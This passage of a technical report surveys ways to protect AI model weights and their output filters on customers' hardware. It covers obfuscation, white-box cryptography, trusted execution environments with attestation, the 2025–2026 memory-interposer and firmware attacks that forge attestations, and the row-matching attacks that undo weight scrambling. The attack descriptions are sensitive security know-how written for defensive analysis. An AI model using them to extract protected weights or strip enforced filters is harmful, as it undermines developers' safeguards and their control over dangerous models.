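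The rest of the proof joins *C* and *D* into a single program with a switch. A program of fixed size can't take in another as large as itself, so Barak and colleagues fed it the code a little at a time in encrypted form. They also built programs whose entire secret anyone who holds the code can recover, however well it is obfuscated. All this depends only on the standard assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

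The result rules out a universal obfuscator, but it doesn't prove that neural networks are impossible to obfuscate, since Barak's programs are contrived and not much like a language model. If someone found a perfect method for models, a developer could seal a model and its output filter into one program, and no user could separate them. That would be a very strong modification control, but users could still copy the sealed program or train a new model on its answers.

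Cryptographers have since concentrated on a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, and one of them is obfuscated, nobody should be able to tell in any reasonable time which one it was. This doesn't guarantee that any particular secret will stay hidden. But Goldwasser and Rothblum showed in 2007 that such a method is in one sense the best possible, since the obfuscated program leaks no more than any other program of the same size that does the same job. Given enough padding, it would therefore hide a model's weights if some way of writing the model would hide them, but not otherwise.

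For years, every proposed method depended on new and poorly tested assumptions, and attackers broke many of the methods. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) gave a construction that is secure if four better-understood mathematical problems are hard to solve. This settled a large theoretical question but didn't produce anything that could run a language model.

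An experiment with an earlier method gives an idea of the overhead. In 2014, researchers published as a challenge a 25-gigabyte obfuscated program that only checked whether its input matched a secret value, as a password check does. Bernstein, Hülsing and colleagues found the secret in 19 minutes with 21 PCs. Jain, Lin and Sahai's method has much better foundations, but it also treats a program as a network of simple logical operations and replaces them with cryptography that takes far more computation. A language model performs billions of multiplications for every token, and each multiplication consists of many such operations.

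### Hiding only the key

Since obfuscating a whole model with a security guarantee isn't feasible, a developer might try to hide something much smaller, such as the key that decrypts the model. White-box cryptography is designed for this. In ordinary decryption software, the key appears in memory as a short string of data. A white-box version mixes the key into a large set of lookup tables beforehand. Each table does part of the decryption and scrambles its result, and the next table undoes that scrambling before it adds its own. The program can decrypt files, but the key never appears in memory by itself. Banks have used the technique in payment apps, and film companies have used it in DRM.

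The WhibOx contests tested how well this works. Designers submitted the source code of programs with a secret key inside, and anyone could try to extract the key. Attackers broke all 94 entries in the 2017 contest, which used AES, and only 13 lasted more than a day. The strongest, by Biryukov and Udovenko, lasted 28 days before Goubin, Paillier and colleagues broke it. Goubin, Rivain and Wang later published an attack that broke the three winning entries from 2019. The 2021 contest used digital signatures instead of AES, and no entry lasted more than two days.

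Commercial products may last longer than the contest entries, which had to be published as source code of limited size. A company can add other obfuscation around its white-box program and replace it regularly. But the contests attracted some of the best designers and attackers in the field, who had no obvious reason to hold back. A few weeks of protection is useful to a film company that changes its keys often, but not much help to a developer that hopes to sell a model for two years.

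A more basic limitation of white-box cryptography is that an attacker who can't find the key can copy the whole decryption program and run it on the model file to get the decrypted weights. Designers can try to tie the program to one device, but that device needs the decrypted weights to run the model, so they can't be hidden from it.

### Why homomorphic encryption doesn't solve the problem

Homomorphic encryption seems to avoid this difficulty because it lets a computer calculate with numbers that are still encrypted, which protects data on someone else's machine. A hospital, for example, could encrypt a patient's scan and send it to a company that runs a diagnostic model. The company's server would compute an encrypted diagnosis without decrypting the scan, and the hospital would decrypt the diagnosis with its own key.

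In restricted local deployment, the developer could encrypt the weights with its own key, and the user's computer could run the model on her question without decrypting them. But the answer would also be encrypted with the developer's key. The user would need that key to read the answer, and she could then use it to decrypt the weights.

The developer could keep the key on its own server and decrypt answers on request. But the product would no longer work offline, and the server would have to check that each request contained a real answer, because a user could send pieces of the encrypted weights instead. A local program that held the key and decrypted only finished answers would solve both problems, but it would have to hide the key from the owner of the machine it runs on, so the developer would again need obfuscation.

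Even if the weights stayed perfectly secret, people could still copy the product. In *Can model inference only work on certain device (no network)?*, a thread on the forum of Zama, which makes homomorphic encryption software, a user named w_m asked whether the technology could keep a model on one iPad without a network connection. Someone replied that it could protect the weights in principle, but that anyone can run the encrypted computation, so a user could copy it to another machine. They recommended running some layers on a server instead. These methods are also slow, and Nayan and colleagues judged them "far from practical" for real applications.

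### Skilled labour, and AI that supplies it

No method that is fast enough to use guarantees security. Obfuscation protects a model by making an attacker spend more hours of skilled work, as Denuvo does for computer games. FairPlay held up against one consultant, but a larger team with more time might get further. How long the protection lasts therefore depends on what that work costs, and AI is making some of it cheaper.

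Developers often compile a model for a phone into a compact form that can produce answers but can't be trained further and is hard for a person to read. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe two tools from 2024 that turn compiled models back into editable ones. One of them, REDLC, uses neural networks to recognise the parts of a compiled model and rebuild it in a standard format. It recovered 18 models with well-known designs with 99% accuracy, but a model with an unusual architecture might be harder to recover.

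The other tool, REOM, converted 92.6% of 244 models from real products into a form that researchers could examine and debug. When its developers looked for inputs that would fool the models, they succeeded 89.03% of the time with the converted versions, compared with 10.23% when they could only send inputs and read outputs. The converted versions let them calculate how a small change to the input would affect the answer, using information that compiling the models had hidden but not removed.

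Understanding unfamiliar software is harder to automate, and it is closer to what an attacker faces with a protected app. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI assistance helped people with this task. Its 48 participants, half of them novices, analysed programs without the source code. With a language model, novices understood nearly twice as much as without one, and reached about the level of the experts. The experts gained little overall, although participants recognised standard algorithms up to 2.4 times faster. The model also made false statements, some of which misled participants.

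For a developer, the improvement among novices matters more than the speed-up. Obfuscation has always relied on there being few hobbyists skilled enough to break it. If many more people can work at that level, a popular product will face more attackers at once, even if none of them is better than the best human expert. AI systems have also become more capable since the study, so its figures are probably too low for an attacker starting today.

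But neither the programs in the study nor the models that REDLC and REOM recovered were protected by anything like FairPlay. No comparable study measures how much easier AI makes it to break a heavily obfuscated commercial product, so the 2.4-fold figure should not be applied to one. Defenders can use the same AI tools to rewrite their obfuscation more often, which would make an attacker's notes on the previous version less useful. This protects the key and the licence check more than the weights, because an attacker who reads the decrypted weights from memory can skip most of the obfuscated code.

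## Releasing the weights only to trusted hardware

Encrypting the file on disk leaves the weights exposed in memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to protect them there too. The processor encrypts a protected program's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, and prevents the operating system from reading that memory or attaching a debugger. Intel's SGX protects a single program this way. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which is more convenient for inference software that depends on many other programs.

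Closed memory wouldn't help the developer much if the customer could choose what runs inside it. She could load her own program and have it write the weights to disk when they arrive. The chip therefore also performs attestation. It computes a fingerprint, called a measurement, of the software loaded into the TEE and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The developer can then check remotely which program is running before sending it anything secret.

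*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security firm Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes how to run a language model while releasing its weights only to trusted hardware. Much of the design concerns cloud providers, but the paper also lists deployment on a customer's own premises, without sharing the model with the customer, as one of its uses.

### How the key reaches the model

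In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads inside TEEs, released an open standard for this kind of deployment, the Weight Custody Manifest. One of its executives summed up the aim as "WCM protects the model from the customer", according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. The exchange works like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the customer, who can store them anywhere. The decryption key stays on a server called a key broker.
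2. The customer starts the inference program inside a TEE. The program asks the broker for a challenge, a value that the broker will accept only once.
3. The program supplies a transport key, which anyone can use to lock a message but only the program can use to unlock one. The CPU signs a statement containing the challenge, the measurement of the program and the transport key. If the developer's conditions require it, the graphics processor (GPU) provides signed evidence too.
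4. The broker checks that the signatures are valid, that the certificates behind them lead back to the chip makers, and that nobody has revoked them. It also checks that the challenge is fresh and that the measurement belongs to an approved program.
5. If everything matches, the broker locks the decryption key with the transport key and sends it over. The program unlocks it and decrypts the weights inside the TEE. After any mismatch, the broker sends nothing.

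The challenge stops a customer from replaying an old statement, perhaps one signed before a security flaw was discovered. The measurement stops her from substituting another program. Without the transport key in the signed statement, she could let the approved program pass the checks and then have the broker send the decryption key to her.

OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an Nvidia H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public version's demonstration, however, runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 test cases pass, but they test the protocol's logic against made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Help Net Security pointed out that a builder still has to test the hardware separately, on the machine it plans to use.

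### Getting the weights onto the GPU

Large models do most of their calculation on GPUs, which have their own memory, so the protection has to cover the GPUs too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia does this on a recent generation of chips. The GPU starts up in a confidential mode, and the system encrypts the GPU's links to the CPU and to other GPUs. Anyone deciding whether to trust the machine checks statements from both the CPU and the GPU. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of protected machines, puts both statements in one report, which a single service verifies.

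Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways of delivering the weights to a protected GPU. In the first, only the GPU can obtain the decryption key, and the CPU passes along data it can't read. In the second, a TEE on the CPU decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them for the GPU and sends them over. Nvidia pairs a CPU TEE with a protected GPU, which fits the second description, so a failure in either chip can expose the weights.

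Outsiders also have trouble judging how good the GPU's protection is. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu and colleagues tried to reconstruct how it works and called the system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

### Filters that come with the key

The broker's list of approved programs lets this scheme control how customers use the model as well as protect the weights. Suppose the approved program filters the model's answers, logs every request and has no function for fine-tuning. If a customer deletes the filter, the program's measurement changes and the broker won't release the key. She can't open the weights in other software either, for the same reason. The scheme therefore blocks both of the easy ways to escape Stable Diffusion's filter, editing the program and switching to another one.

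The approved program holds the decrypted weights and must never let them out. For models whose theft would be most dangerous, RAND wanted the code inside the TEE to be fixed in advance, audited and signed. The customer will want to audit it too, because her data passes through it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that the parties share or publish the source code, and that each party compile it separately to confirm that the running program matches. The customer can then read the filter's code but can't remove the filter. If the filter is itself a model, the developer could presumably encrypt its weights along with the main model's.

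An audit can miss bugs in the program, which normally includes parts of Linux and large libraries such as PyTorch. A bug in any of these could let the customer run her own code inside the TEE. After the developer fixes such a bug, the broker must stop accepting the old version. Otherwise, the customer can keep a copy, start it and receive the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack (an enclave is another name for a TEE).

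Logs and quotas are harder to enforce than filters because they need a record that survives a restart. The customer controls the disk and the network. She can delete a log, or reset the query count to yesterday's by restoring an old copy of the disk, unless the program keeps its records somewhere she can't alter. One solution is to have the program stop when it can't send its log to the developer, but this requires a permanent connection.

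Once the program has the key, it can run offline for some time, and a developer that wants to cut off a customer can refuse the next key request. A site with no outside connection needs its own broker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the guarantee is broken if anyone but the model's owner controls the broker and only software rules protect it. The broker can also run inside a TEE, but a customer who can defeat the TEE can then attack the broker directly.

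### One secret inside the chip

A broker never sees the customer's machine. It sees signatures, and a signature made with a stolen key looks exactly like a genuine one.

Suppose a customer has extracted the key her processor uses to sign attestations. She can now write a statement on a laptop saying that the approved program is running in a TEE, include her own transport key and sign it. The signature is valid, the challenge is fresh and the measurement is on the list, so the broker sends the decryption key to the laptop. She now has the weights without the filter, the log or the ban on fine-tuning, and she did not have to find a bug in the inference program or even run it.

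So the security of the arrangement depends on how hard it is to extract that signing key from a chip. In autumn 2025, three attacks showed that extracting it cost much less than many people had assumed.

### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

A server's memory sits on modules that plug into the motherboard. All three attacks used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot and lets the attacker access the signals passing between them.

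Those signals are encrypted, but if the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted version is the same both times. An eavesdropper can't read the data directly, but she can notice repetitions and gradually work out which encrypted values stand for which contents. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) identifies this weakness as a major root cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail.

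Intel's earlier SGX for consumer PCs, which Ultra HD Blu-ray playback once relied on, prevented this kind of eavesdropping by varying the encryption with every write. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), the server version dropped this protection as part of increasing the protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. A large language model would not fit in 512 MB, so the change that made TEEs big enough for such models also left them open to eavesdropping.

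Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built the Battering RAM board for less than 50 euros. It works with DDR4, an older type of memory. The security news site The Hacker News (2025) reported that the board behaves normally while the server starts up. Flipping a switch then makes it silently redirect protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The attack worked against Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, and on SGX it let the researchers read and change protected memory at will. KU Leuven added that someone with access to the motherboard could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

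WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes memory traffic. It also needs DDR4 memory, and SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* put the cost of the second-hand electronics at under $1,000. The team extracted the key that SGX uses for attestation. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review of the attacks by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, put the time required at under 45 minutes. The team then used a forged attestation to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data in TEEs, and received the secret from which the network derives its keys. A key broker for model weights that accepted a forged attestation would likewise give the attacker the decryption key.

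The same two universities followed WireTap with TEE.fail at the end of October. It works with DDR5, the memory in current servers, and the equipment again costs less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues wrote that a hobbyist could make the board with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The Ritual engineer estimated that the attack itself takes about 15 minutes, while a news report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) called it a three-minute attack. The attack also requires control of the operating system's kernel, which a server's owner already has.

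TEE.fail recovered different kinds of keys from Intel and AMD machines. On fully updated Intel machines, Chuang and colleagues extracted a key that let them sign false reports for both SGX and TDX. On AMD's latest server chips, they recovered a signing key that belonged to software inside a protected virtual machine, a serious leak that does not by itself let an attacker forge AMD's attestations.

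With the CPU's attestation under their control, the attackers presented a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, so they didn't need to break Nvidia's GPU. They then ran a language-model interface that passed Nvidia's checks with no TEE protection. When a model passes through a TEE on the CPU, the GPU's encryption comes too late, because an attacker may already have used a forged CPU attestation to get the key to the weights.

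When the TEE.fail attack was published, The Hacker News reported no known use of it outside the laboratory, but anyone who had used it to steal a model would probably not have disclosed it.

### Physical access as somebody else's problem

Neither Intel nor AMD treated the attacks as flaws to fix. In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality and no integrity protection against an attacker with physical access. It declined to issue a CVE, the standard identifier for a security vulnerability. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position on newer processors. AMD also considered physical attacks out of scope and planned no mitigations.

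Intel pointed to an integrity feature on newer Xeon processors that can help against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory addresses. It didn't claim the feature helps against an interposer that only reads memory traffic. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that no microcode update (a patch to the processor's built-in instructions) can change how existing chips encrypt memory. A vulnerable server therefore stays vulnerable until somebody replaces the processor.

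The vendors' position is defensible for a cloud, because these TEEs were designed for data centres, where the operator restricts physical access to the motherboards. The Ritual engineer described Google's centres as having armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control. Smuggling an interposer in and out would involve several people, any of whom might reveal the attack.

In restricted local deployment, the customer has physical access to the motherboard and employs any guards. She can take the server out of service for a week, practise on a second one and install any operating system. Physical attacks, which the manufacturers exclude from their security promises, are therefore the ones that a developer shipping its weights most needs to stop. Other designs that build on the same chips often exclude them too. _PAL*M_ (2026), a method for proving facts about a generative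 model with Intel's TDX and an Nvidia H100, leaves out of scope both probing of the memory bus and physically swapped GPUs.

This falls well short of RAND's two highest security levels, intended for models with dangerous capabilities, which require the TEE to include protection against physical attacks. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, aims to make reading a TEE's contents economically unattractive to whoever owns or runs the machine. That aim is hard to reconcile with an attack whose equipment costs $1,000, a trivial expense for someone after a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

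Blockchain networks had already tried something close to restricted local deployment. Some let anyone's machine join and receive shared secrets if it presented a valid attestation. The Ritual engineer found that every network that published a response to the attacks either already had further admission controls or added them afterwards. These operators had money at stake, so their decision not to rely on attestation alone is perhaps the best practical evidence that it isn't enough.

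### Attacks and hardware in 2026

The 2025 attacks required someone to open the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) describes an attack that uses only software. It works on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP, and recovers the root secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys.

AMD had designed those keys to survive a break in old firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip's security processor. In simplified form, the chip starts with a root secret *s*₂₅₅ and applies a one-way function *H* repeatedly:

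*s*ᵢ₋₁ = *H*(*s*ᵢ)

Firmware with security version *v* receives only *s*ᵥ. It can calculate the secrets for older versions by applying *H*, but it can't run *H* backwards to get the secret for a newer one. An attacker who breaks version 5 therefore can't sign as version 6, and a developer can restore trust by requiring the update.

Shen and Qin attacked the secret at the start of the chain, *s*₂₅₅. Someone who has it can derive the secret for every firmware version and forge a report that the chip runs fully updated firmware. A further update won't help, because its key will come from the same root. They reported the first part of the attack to AMD in January and the second in April, and have since published code for the full attack. Their result applies to Milan and doesn't establish that later AMD processors have the same flaw. A broker could reasonably stop accepting Milan chips, but customers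 who had bought them would then need new servers.

Some other leaks matter less for weights. TDXRay, a research tool, lets a machine's operator trace which parts of memory a TDX virtual machine uses. In a notice also titled *TDXRay*, about the implications for its own products, AMD called such techniques known, documented and out of scope. Memory access patterns can reveal a lot about a program whose behaviour depends on secret data. However, most language models read all their weights in much the same order for every token, so the order probably reveals little about the weights' values.

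No replacement hardware seems close. Sakurai judged in September 2026 that waiting for robust hardware fixes was unrealistic, partly because the consumer version of SGX that resisted these attacks had been discontinued over its performance. Arm has a competing TEE design, CCA, but Sakurai had to test it in an emulator because no production hardware was available. The Ritual engineer described research into open chips that regenerate their signing key from tiny physical variations in the silicon. Probing the chip tends to destroy those variations. The project for the signing component alone will take four years.

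### Limiting the machines that can ask

A developer can still make a stolen signing key much less useful. The manufacturer's certificate ties each key to a specific chip. If the broker has a list of the chips the developer has approved, it won't release the weights for a key from any other chip, even if the forged statement is perfect. An attacker could practise on an old server bought online, but would have to extract the key from an approved machine to get the weights.

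Sakurai's TEE Anchor works in a similar way. An organisation issues certificates for the machines it manages, and a remote party checks the certificate alongside the ordinary attestation. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds. Intel has a comparable mechanism for its own chips, and AMD has one aimed at cloud providers. But Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's machines. When the organisation is the customer, its certificate shows that the server is within reach of the party the developer is guarding against. The developer, or an inspector it trusts, would have to issue the certificate instead.

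Revocation is useful if the developer discovers a theft in time. Manufacturers can be slow to revoke a compromised chip after it is reported, so Sakurai recommends that organisations keep their own revocation lists. A broker run by the developer can refuse a chip immediately, but it is difficult to find out which chip to refuse. A customer who forges one statement on the day her server was due to restart looks like any other customer, and she needs the decryption key only once.

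Refusing to issue further keys works better against users who haven't broken the protections. A customer whose licence expires loses the model at the next restart, and a developer that finds a flaw in its filter can refuse keys to anyone still running the old version. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest logging every use of the key server and, for particularly risky models, keeping it offline except when someone needs to load the weights. They also advise against using the same key for too many copies. Separate keys limit the damage if one key leaks, but they don't help if the weights themselves leak.

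The remaining option is to protect the servers physically. The developer could supply them in a locked rack that detects tampering and erases its keys when somebody opens it. It could also send inspectors or require the rack to be kept in a third party's data centre. Seals matter because Battering RAM leaves no trace in the system for an inspector to find. Maintenance also becomes awkward, because a technician who replaces a faulty memory module has the access an attacker needs. A rack can't stop a software attack like Shen and Qin's unless it also keeps the customer from changing the firmware.

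The more tightly a developer controls access to the hardware, the less the product resembles local deployment. A sealed rack that only the developer's staff may open, kept in a third party's guarded building, is close to a small private cloud. That may be acceptable to a customer whose main concern is keeping data inside the country, but it won't suit one that wants a model on its own factory floor or in a vehicle.

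### Who gets through

The scheme stops ordinary users, who can't get around it by deleting a filter or copying a file. The memory attacks aren't available as a downloadable program either. But ordinary users could still download the weights if someone else extracted and posted them.

A skilled hobbyist can afford an interposer and could probably learn to use one, as TEE.fail was meant to show. But unless he works for a customer, he usually lacks a registered server with permission to request the weights. The scheme should stop most hobbyists if the broker accepts only chips on a strict list, but they have a much better chance if it accepts any genuine Intel processor.

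A commercial rival can get a registered machine by buying a licence or paying someone who has one. Its engineers can then work on the machine for as long as they want. Getting past the technical barriers would take some equipment and perhaps a few weeks' work, far less than training a comparable model. The contract that a hosting customer signs may deter a rival more than the chip does.

The scheme doesn't stop a state, which can physically open a server in one of its own agencies. A state might also be able to forge an attestation statement for a registered chip without touching the machine. Sakurai notes that the manufacturer knows the attestation key or the secret behind it, and the Ritual engineer speculated that a government could force a chip maker to hand over such secrets.

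## Splitting the model between protected and exposed parts

Some servers have TEEs large enough for a big model, but phones and most PCs don't. Their protected memory is small, and code running in it usually can't use the GPU. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) says that running a whole neural network in such a TEE can make it up to 50 times slower. In *Amulet*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) couldn't fit GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards, into their test laptop's TEE.

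The usual answer is to split the model, which researchers call partitioned inference. A small part runs in the TEE, and the GPU runs the rest in memory that the machine's owner can read. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes this as the mainstream approach. A developer could also keep the small part on its own server. In both cases, the exposed part must be nearly useless without the protected part.

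### Choosing what to hide

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, and designers have disagreed about which layers to hide. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 15 designs and tested five. DarkneTZ hides the last layer, and Serdab hides the first four. Magnitude hides the largest 1% of the weights. SOTER hides a random 20% of the layers and multiplies the others by a secret number. ShadowNet leaves all the large layers exposed but scrambles their weights.

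The developers in these tests had fine-tuned a public model on private data. The attacker downloaded a public model with the same architecture, copied the exposed weights into it, and then trained it on the product's answers to a set of inputs less than 1% the size of the training set.

On average, the stolen copies were about four times as accurate as those made by an attacker who saw only the product's answers. In one test, the product was ResNet18, an image classifier that sorted pictures into 100 categories. The attacker's copy was right 82% of the time when the model had no protection, between 70% and 79% when it was protected by one of the five designs, and 15% when the attacker had only its answers to learn from. ShadowNet did worst overall, with the attacker recovering 95% of its scrambled weights.

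Hiding more of the model made it harder to steal. The four designs with an adjustable hidden part needed an average of 82% to 95% of the computation inside the TEE to make theft as hard as it is from the model's answers alone. The required share was also hard to predict. When the TEE held the last layers of a network called AlexNet, 39% of the computation was enough for two image datasets, but the other two needed 100%.

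Zhang and colleagues blamed the practice of fine-tuning a model before splitting it. Fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, so the exposed part then contains private information. Their design, TEESlice, splits first. It runs an unmodified public model on the GPU and trains small add-on pieces that stay in the TEE. An attacker gains little from the exposed weights, since anyone can download them. The attacker's copies of the model were only 1.23 times as accurate as copies made from its answers alone, and the TEE did about 5% of the computation.

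TEESlice ran 6 to 47 times as fast as a model held entirely in the TEE, while unprotected models ran 37 to 76 times as fast. But TEESlice protects only what the developer adds to a public model, so a company that trained a large model from scratch would have to publish most of it to use this method.

In a similar arrangement for language models, the TEE holds adapters, small sets of extra weights that contain everything fine-tuning has added. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that traffic between the TEE and the rest of the machine makes this too slow, and proposes hiding only the adapters that would help a thief most. The developer then has to judge which parts matter, as with DarkneTZ and Magnitude.

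### Scrambling a layer

A developer who can't hide most of the weights can scramble them instead and keep the instructions for unscrambling in the TEE. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers, *x*, by a matrix of weights, *W*. Each row of *W* produces one number in the output, *y*:

*y* = *Wx*

The developer chooses a matrix *D* that multiplies each row of *W* by its own secret scale, and a matrix *P* that puts the rows in a secret order. The GPU receives only the scrambled weights:

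*W′* = *PDW*

When the GPU multiplies *x* by *W′*, it gets the right numbers at the wrong scales and in the wrong order. The TEE then puts them back in order and divides out the scales:

*y* = *D*⁻¹*P*⁻¹(*W′x*)

The TEE does little of the computation. In a layer with *n* rows and *n* columns, the GPU performs *n*² multiplications for each token, while the TEE performs about *n*. The smaller versions of GPT-2 and Google's language model BERT have layers with *n* = 768, so the TEE does several hundred times less work.

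The TEE also has to disguise *x*, or the owner could learn about the weights by comparing inputs with outputs. It adds a list of random numbers, *r*, to *x* before sending it to the GPU, then subtracts *W′r* from the result. The TEE or the developer calculates *W′r* in advance.

Suppose the public model has a layer with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the developer's fine-tuning changes them to (1.1, 2.0) and (2.9, 1.1). The developer halves the first row, doubles the second and swaps them. The GPU now holds (5.8, 2.2) and (0.55, 1.0).

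For the input (1, 1), the correct output is (3.1, 4.0), but the GPU calculates (8.0, 1.55). The TEE swaps the two numbers, divides 1.55 by 0.5 and 8.0 by 2, and gets (3.1, 4.0).

### Recovering the weights from their directions

Each row can be drawn as an arrow from the origin. Scaling a row changes the arrow's length, and reordering the rows changes its place in the list, but neither changes its direction. Fine-tuning barely changes the direction either, because the new model relies on what the old one learned. An attacker can therefore match each exposed row to the public row closest to it in direction.

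The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For rows *a* and *b*, the cosine is *a* · *b* / (|*a*||*b*|), where *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching entries and |*a*| is the length of *a*.

| Exposed row | Cosine with public row (1, 2) | Cosine with public row (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (5.8, 2.2) | 0.74 | 0.999 |
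| (0.55, 1.0) | 0.999 | 0.73 |

The attacker can see that the developer swapped the rows, and can then estimate the scales by comparing row lengths. The row (5.8, 2.2) is 1.96 times as long as (3, 1), and (0.55, 1.0) is 0.51 times as long as (1, 2). The true scales were 2 and 0.5. Dividing the rows by the estimated scales gives (2.96, 1.12) and (1.08, 1.96), which are within about 2% of the secret rows. A little training can correct most of the remaining error.

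Matching is easier in a real model because each row has hundreds of numbers, so unrelated rows are almost at right angles. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports a cosine of about 0.999 between a fine-tuned row and its original, compared with about 0.2 for the next-best match.

Wang and colleagues reviewed eight published scrambling schemes and found that seven left the directions unchanged. The eighth, GroupCover, mixes the rows together, which requires much more computation in the TEE. They then attacked five of the seven on BERT, two sizes of GPT-2 and an image model called ViT, skipping the other two because they used the same scrambling as one of the five. They recovered the order of the rows with more than 99% accuracy. Like Zhang's attacker, they used less than 1% of the training data to finish the copy.

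The largest model they tested was GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned to judge whether a film review was positive. It was right 95% of the time, and so were the copies they stole from all five schemes. An attacker who had only the model's answers could make a copy that was right 67% of the time. The scrambling did stop anyone who used the exposed weights unchanged, since a model built that way did little better than guessing.

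One of the broken schemes, TSQP, trains the private model to be less similar to its public relative. This helped only slightly, because a larger difference would have made the private model less accurate. TSQP came out in the same year as the attack, and SOTER, the oldest of the five, came out only three years earlier. All five were academic designs with published descriptions, so a secret commercial scheme might last longer.

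The attack requires a public model related to the private one. Wang and colleagues accept that simple scrambling may still protect a model trained from scratch, which would help a developer that has never released its weights. But some shipped models have public relatives. Gemini Nano 4, for example, is related to Gemma 4. A leaked earlier version of a model could presumably serve the attacker just as well, if the developer had fine-tuned the new version from it.

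Their repair, ArrowCloak, adds a secret row *v* to each row *w* before shuffling. Each row has its own secret multipliers, *p* and *q*:

*w′* = *pw* + *qv*

The secret row *v* is a mixture of the layer's own rows. In the example above, it could be the first fine-tuned row minus the second, which is (−1.8, 0.9). With *p* = 1 and *q* = 2, the row (2.9, 1.1) becomes (−0.7, 2.9). The new row's direction is much closer to that of (1, 2) than to that of (3, 1), so the attacker matches it to the wrong row. The TEE multiplies *v* by the input once for each layer and uses the result to correct every output.

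When ArrowCloak protected the model, the stolen copies were on average only 10% more accurate than copies made from the model's answers alone. GPT2-XL took 6.4 seconds per input with ArrowCloak, compared with 23.3 seconds entirely inside the TEE and 4.3 seconds in a split design that doesn't protect the weights.

Wang and colleagues also connect ArrowCloak's security to learning with errors, a mathematical problem in which random noise hides a secret and which cryptographers believe is hard to solve. ArrowCloak has no such noise, so the argument treats the difference between the public and fine-tuned weights as the noise. Statistical tests gave no evidence that this difference isn't normally distributed, but that is a weaker guarantee than drawing the noise at random.

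### Amulet and MirageNet

ArrowCloak still sends data in and out of the TEE at every layer. Mao and colleagues designed Amulet, published in December 2025, to do so only twice for each input. The TEE disguises the input, the GPU runs the whole scrambled model, and the TEE recovers the answer.

To do this, Amulet scrambles each layer so that its output is already in the form the next layer expects. In simplified form, it replaces *W* with

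*W′* = *BWA*⁻¹

where *A* and *B* are matrices of random numbers. The input arrives as *Ax*, so the GPU calculates *BWA*⁻¹*Ax*, which equals *By*. The next layer is built to accept inputs scrambled with *B*. Since *A* and *B* mix all the rows and columns together, the directions of the original rows don't survive.

The simple functions between the layers cause the difficulty. One of them, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Applied to 3 and −1, it gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3. If the scrambling has already added the two numbers together, ReLU receives 2 and returns 2, and the TEE can't recover the right answer from that. Shuffling avoids this problem because ReLU treats each number separately. For this step, Amulet therefore converts the mixture into a shuffled list, multiplies the values by random numbers to hide them, and then converts the result back.

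Mao and colleagues tested Amulet on 12 models, including BERT and four sizes of GPT-2. Running a model with Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as running it unprotected on the GPU, but was eight or nine times as fast as running everything in the TEE. The answers were almost identical to the original model's. The scrambled files were larger, and one image model grew from 223 MB to 677 MB.

The timings exclude some preparation. Amulet needs fresh random material for every input, and generating it took 0.72 seconds for the smallest GPT-2. Mao and colleagues suggest doing this while the device is idle. That works well for their test task, in which the model runs once to label a sentence. A chatbot runs its model once for every token, so if each run needed new material, a 200-token reply would need almost two and a half minutes of preparation.

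Mao and colleagues offer a proof that the scrambled weights reveal nothing about the originals. They also compared the statistics of the two sets of weights and found them very different. The rest of their evaluation covers speed, accuracy and storage, so the case for Amulet's security rests mainly on the proof.

*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, January 2026) describes a narrower method, ConvShatter, which works on convolutional layers. Image models use these layers to slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across a picture. ConvShatter subtracts a secret combination of shared kernels from each original kernel, adds decoys and shuffles the full set. The GPU computes with all these kernels, and the TEE combines the genuine results in the right proportions and discards the rest.

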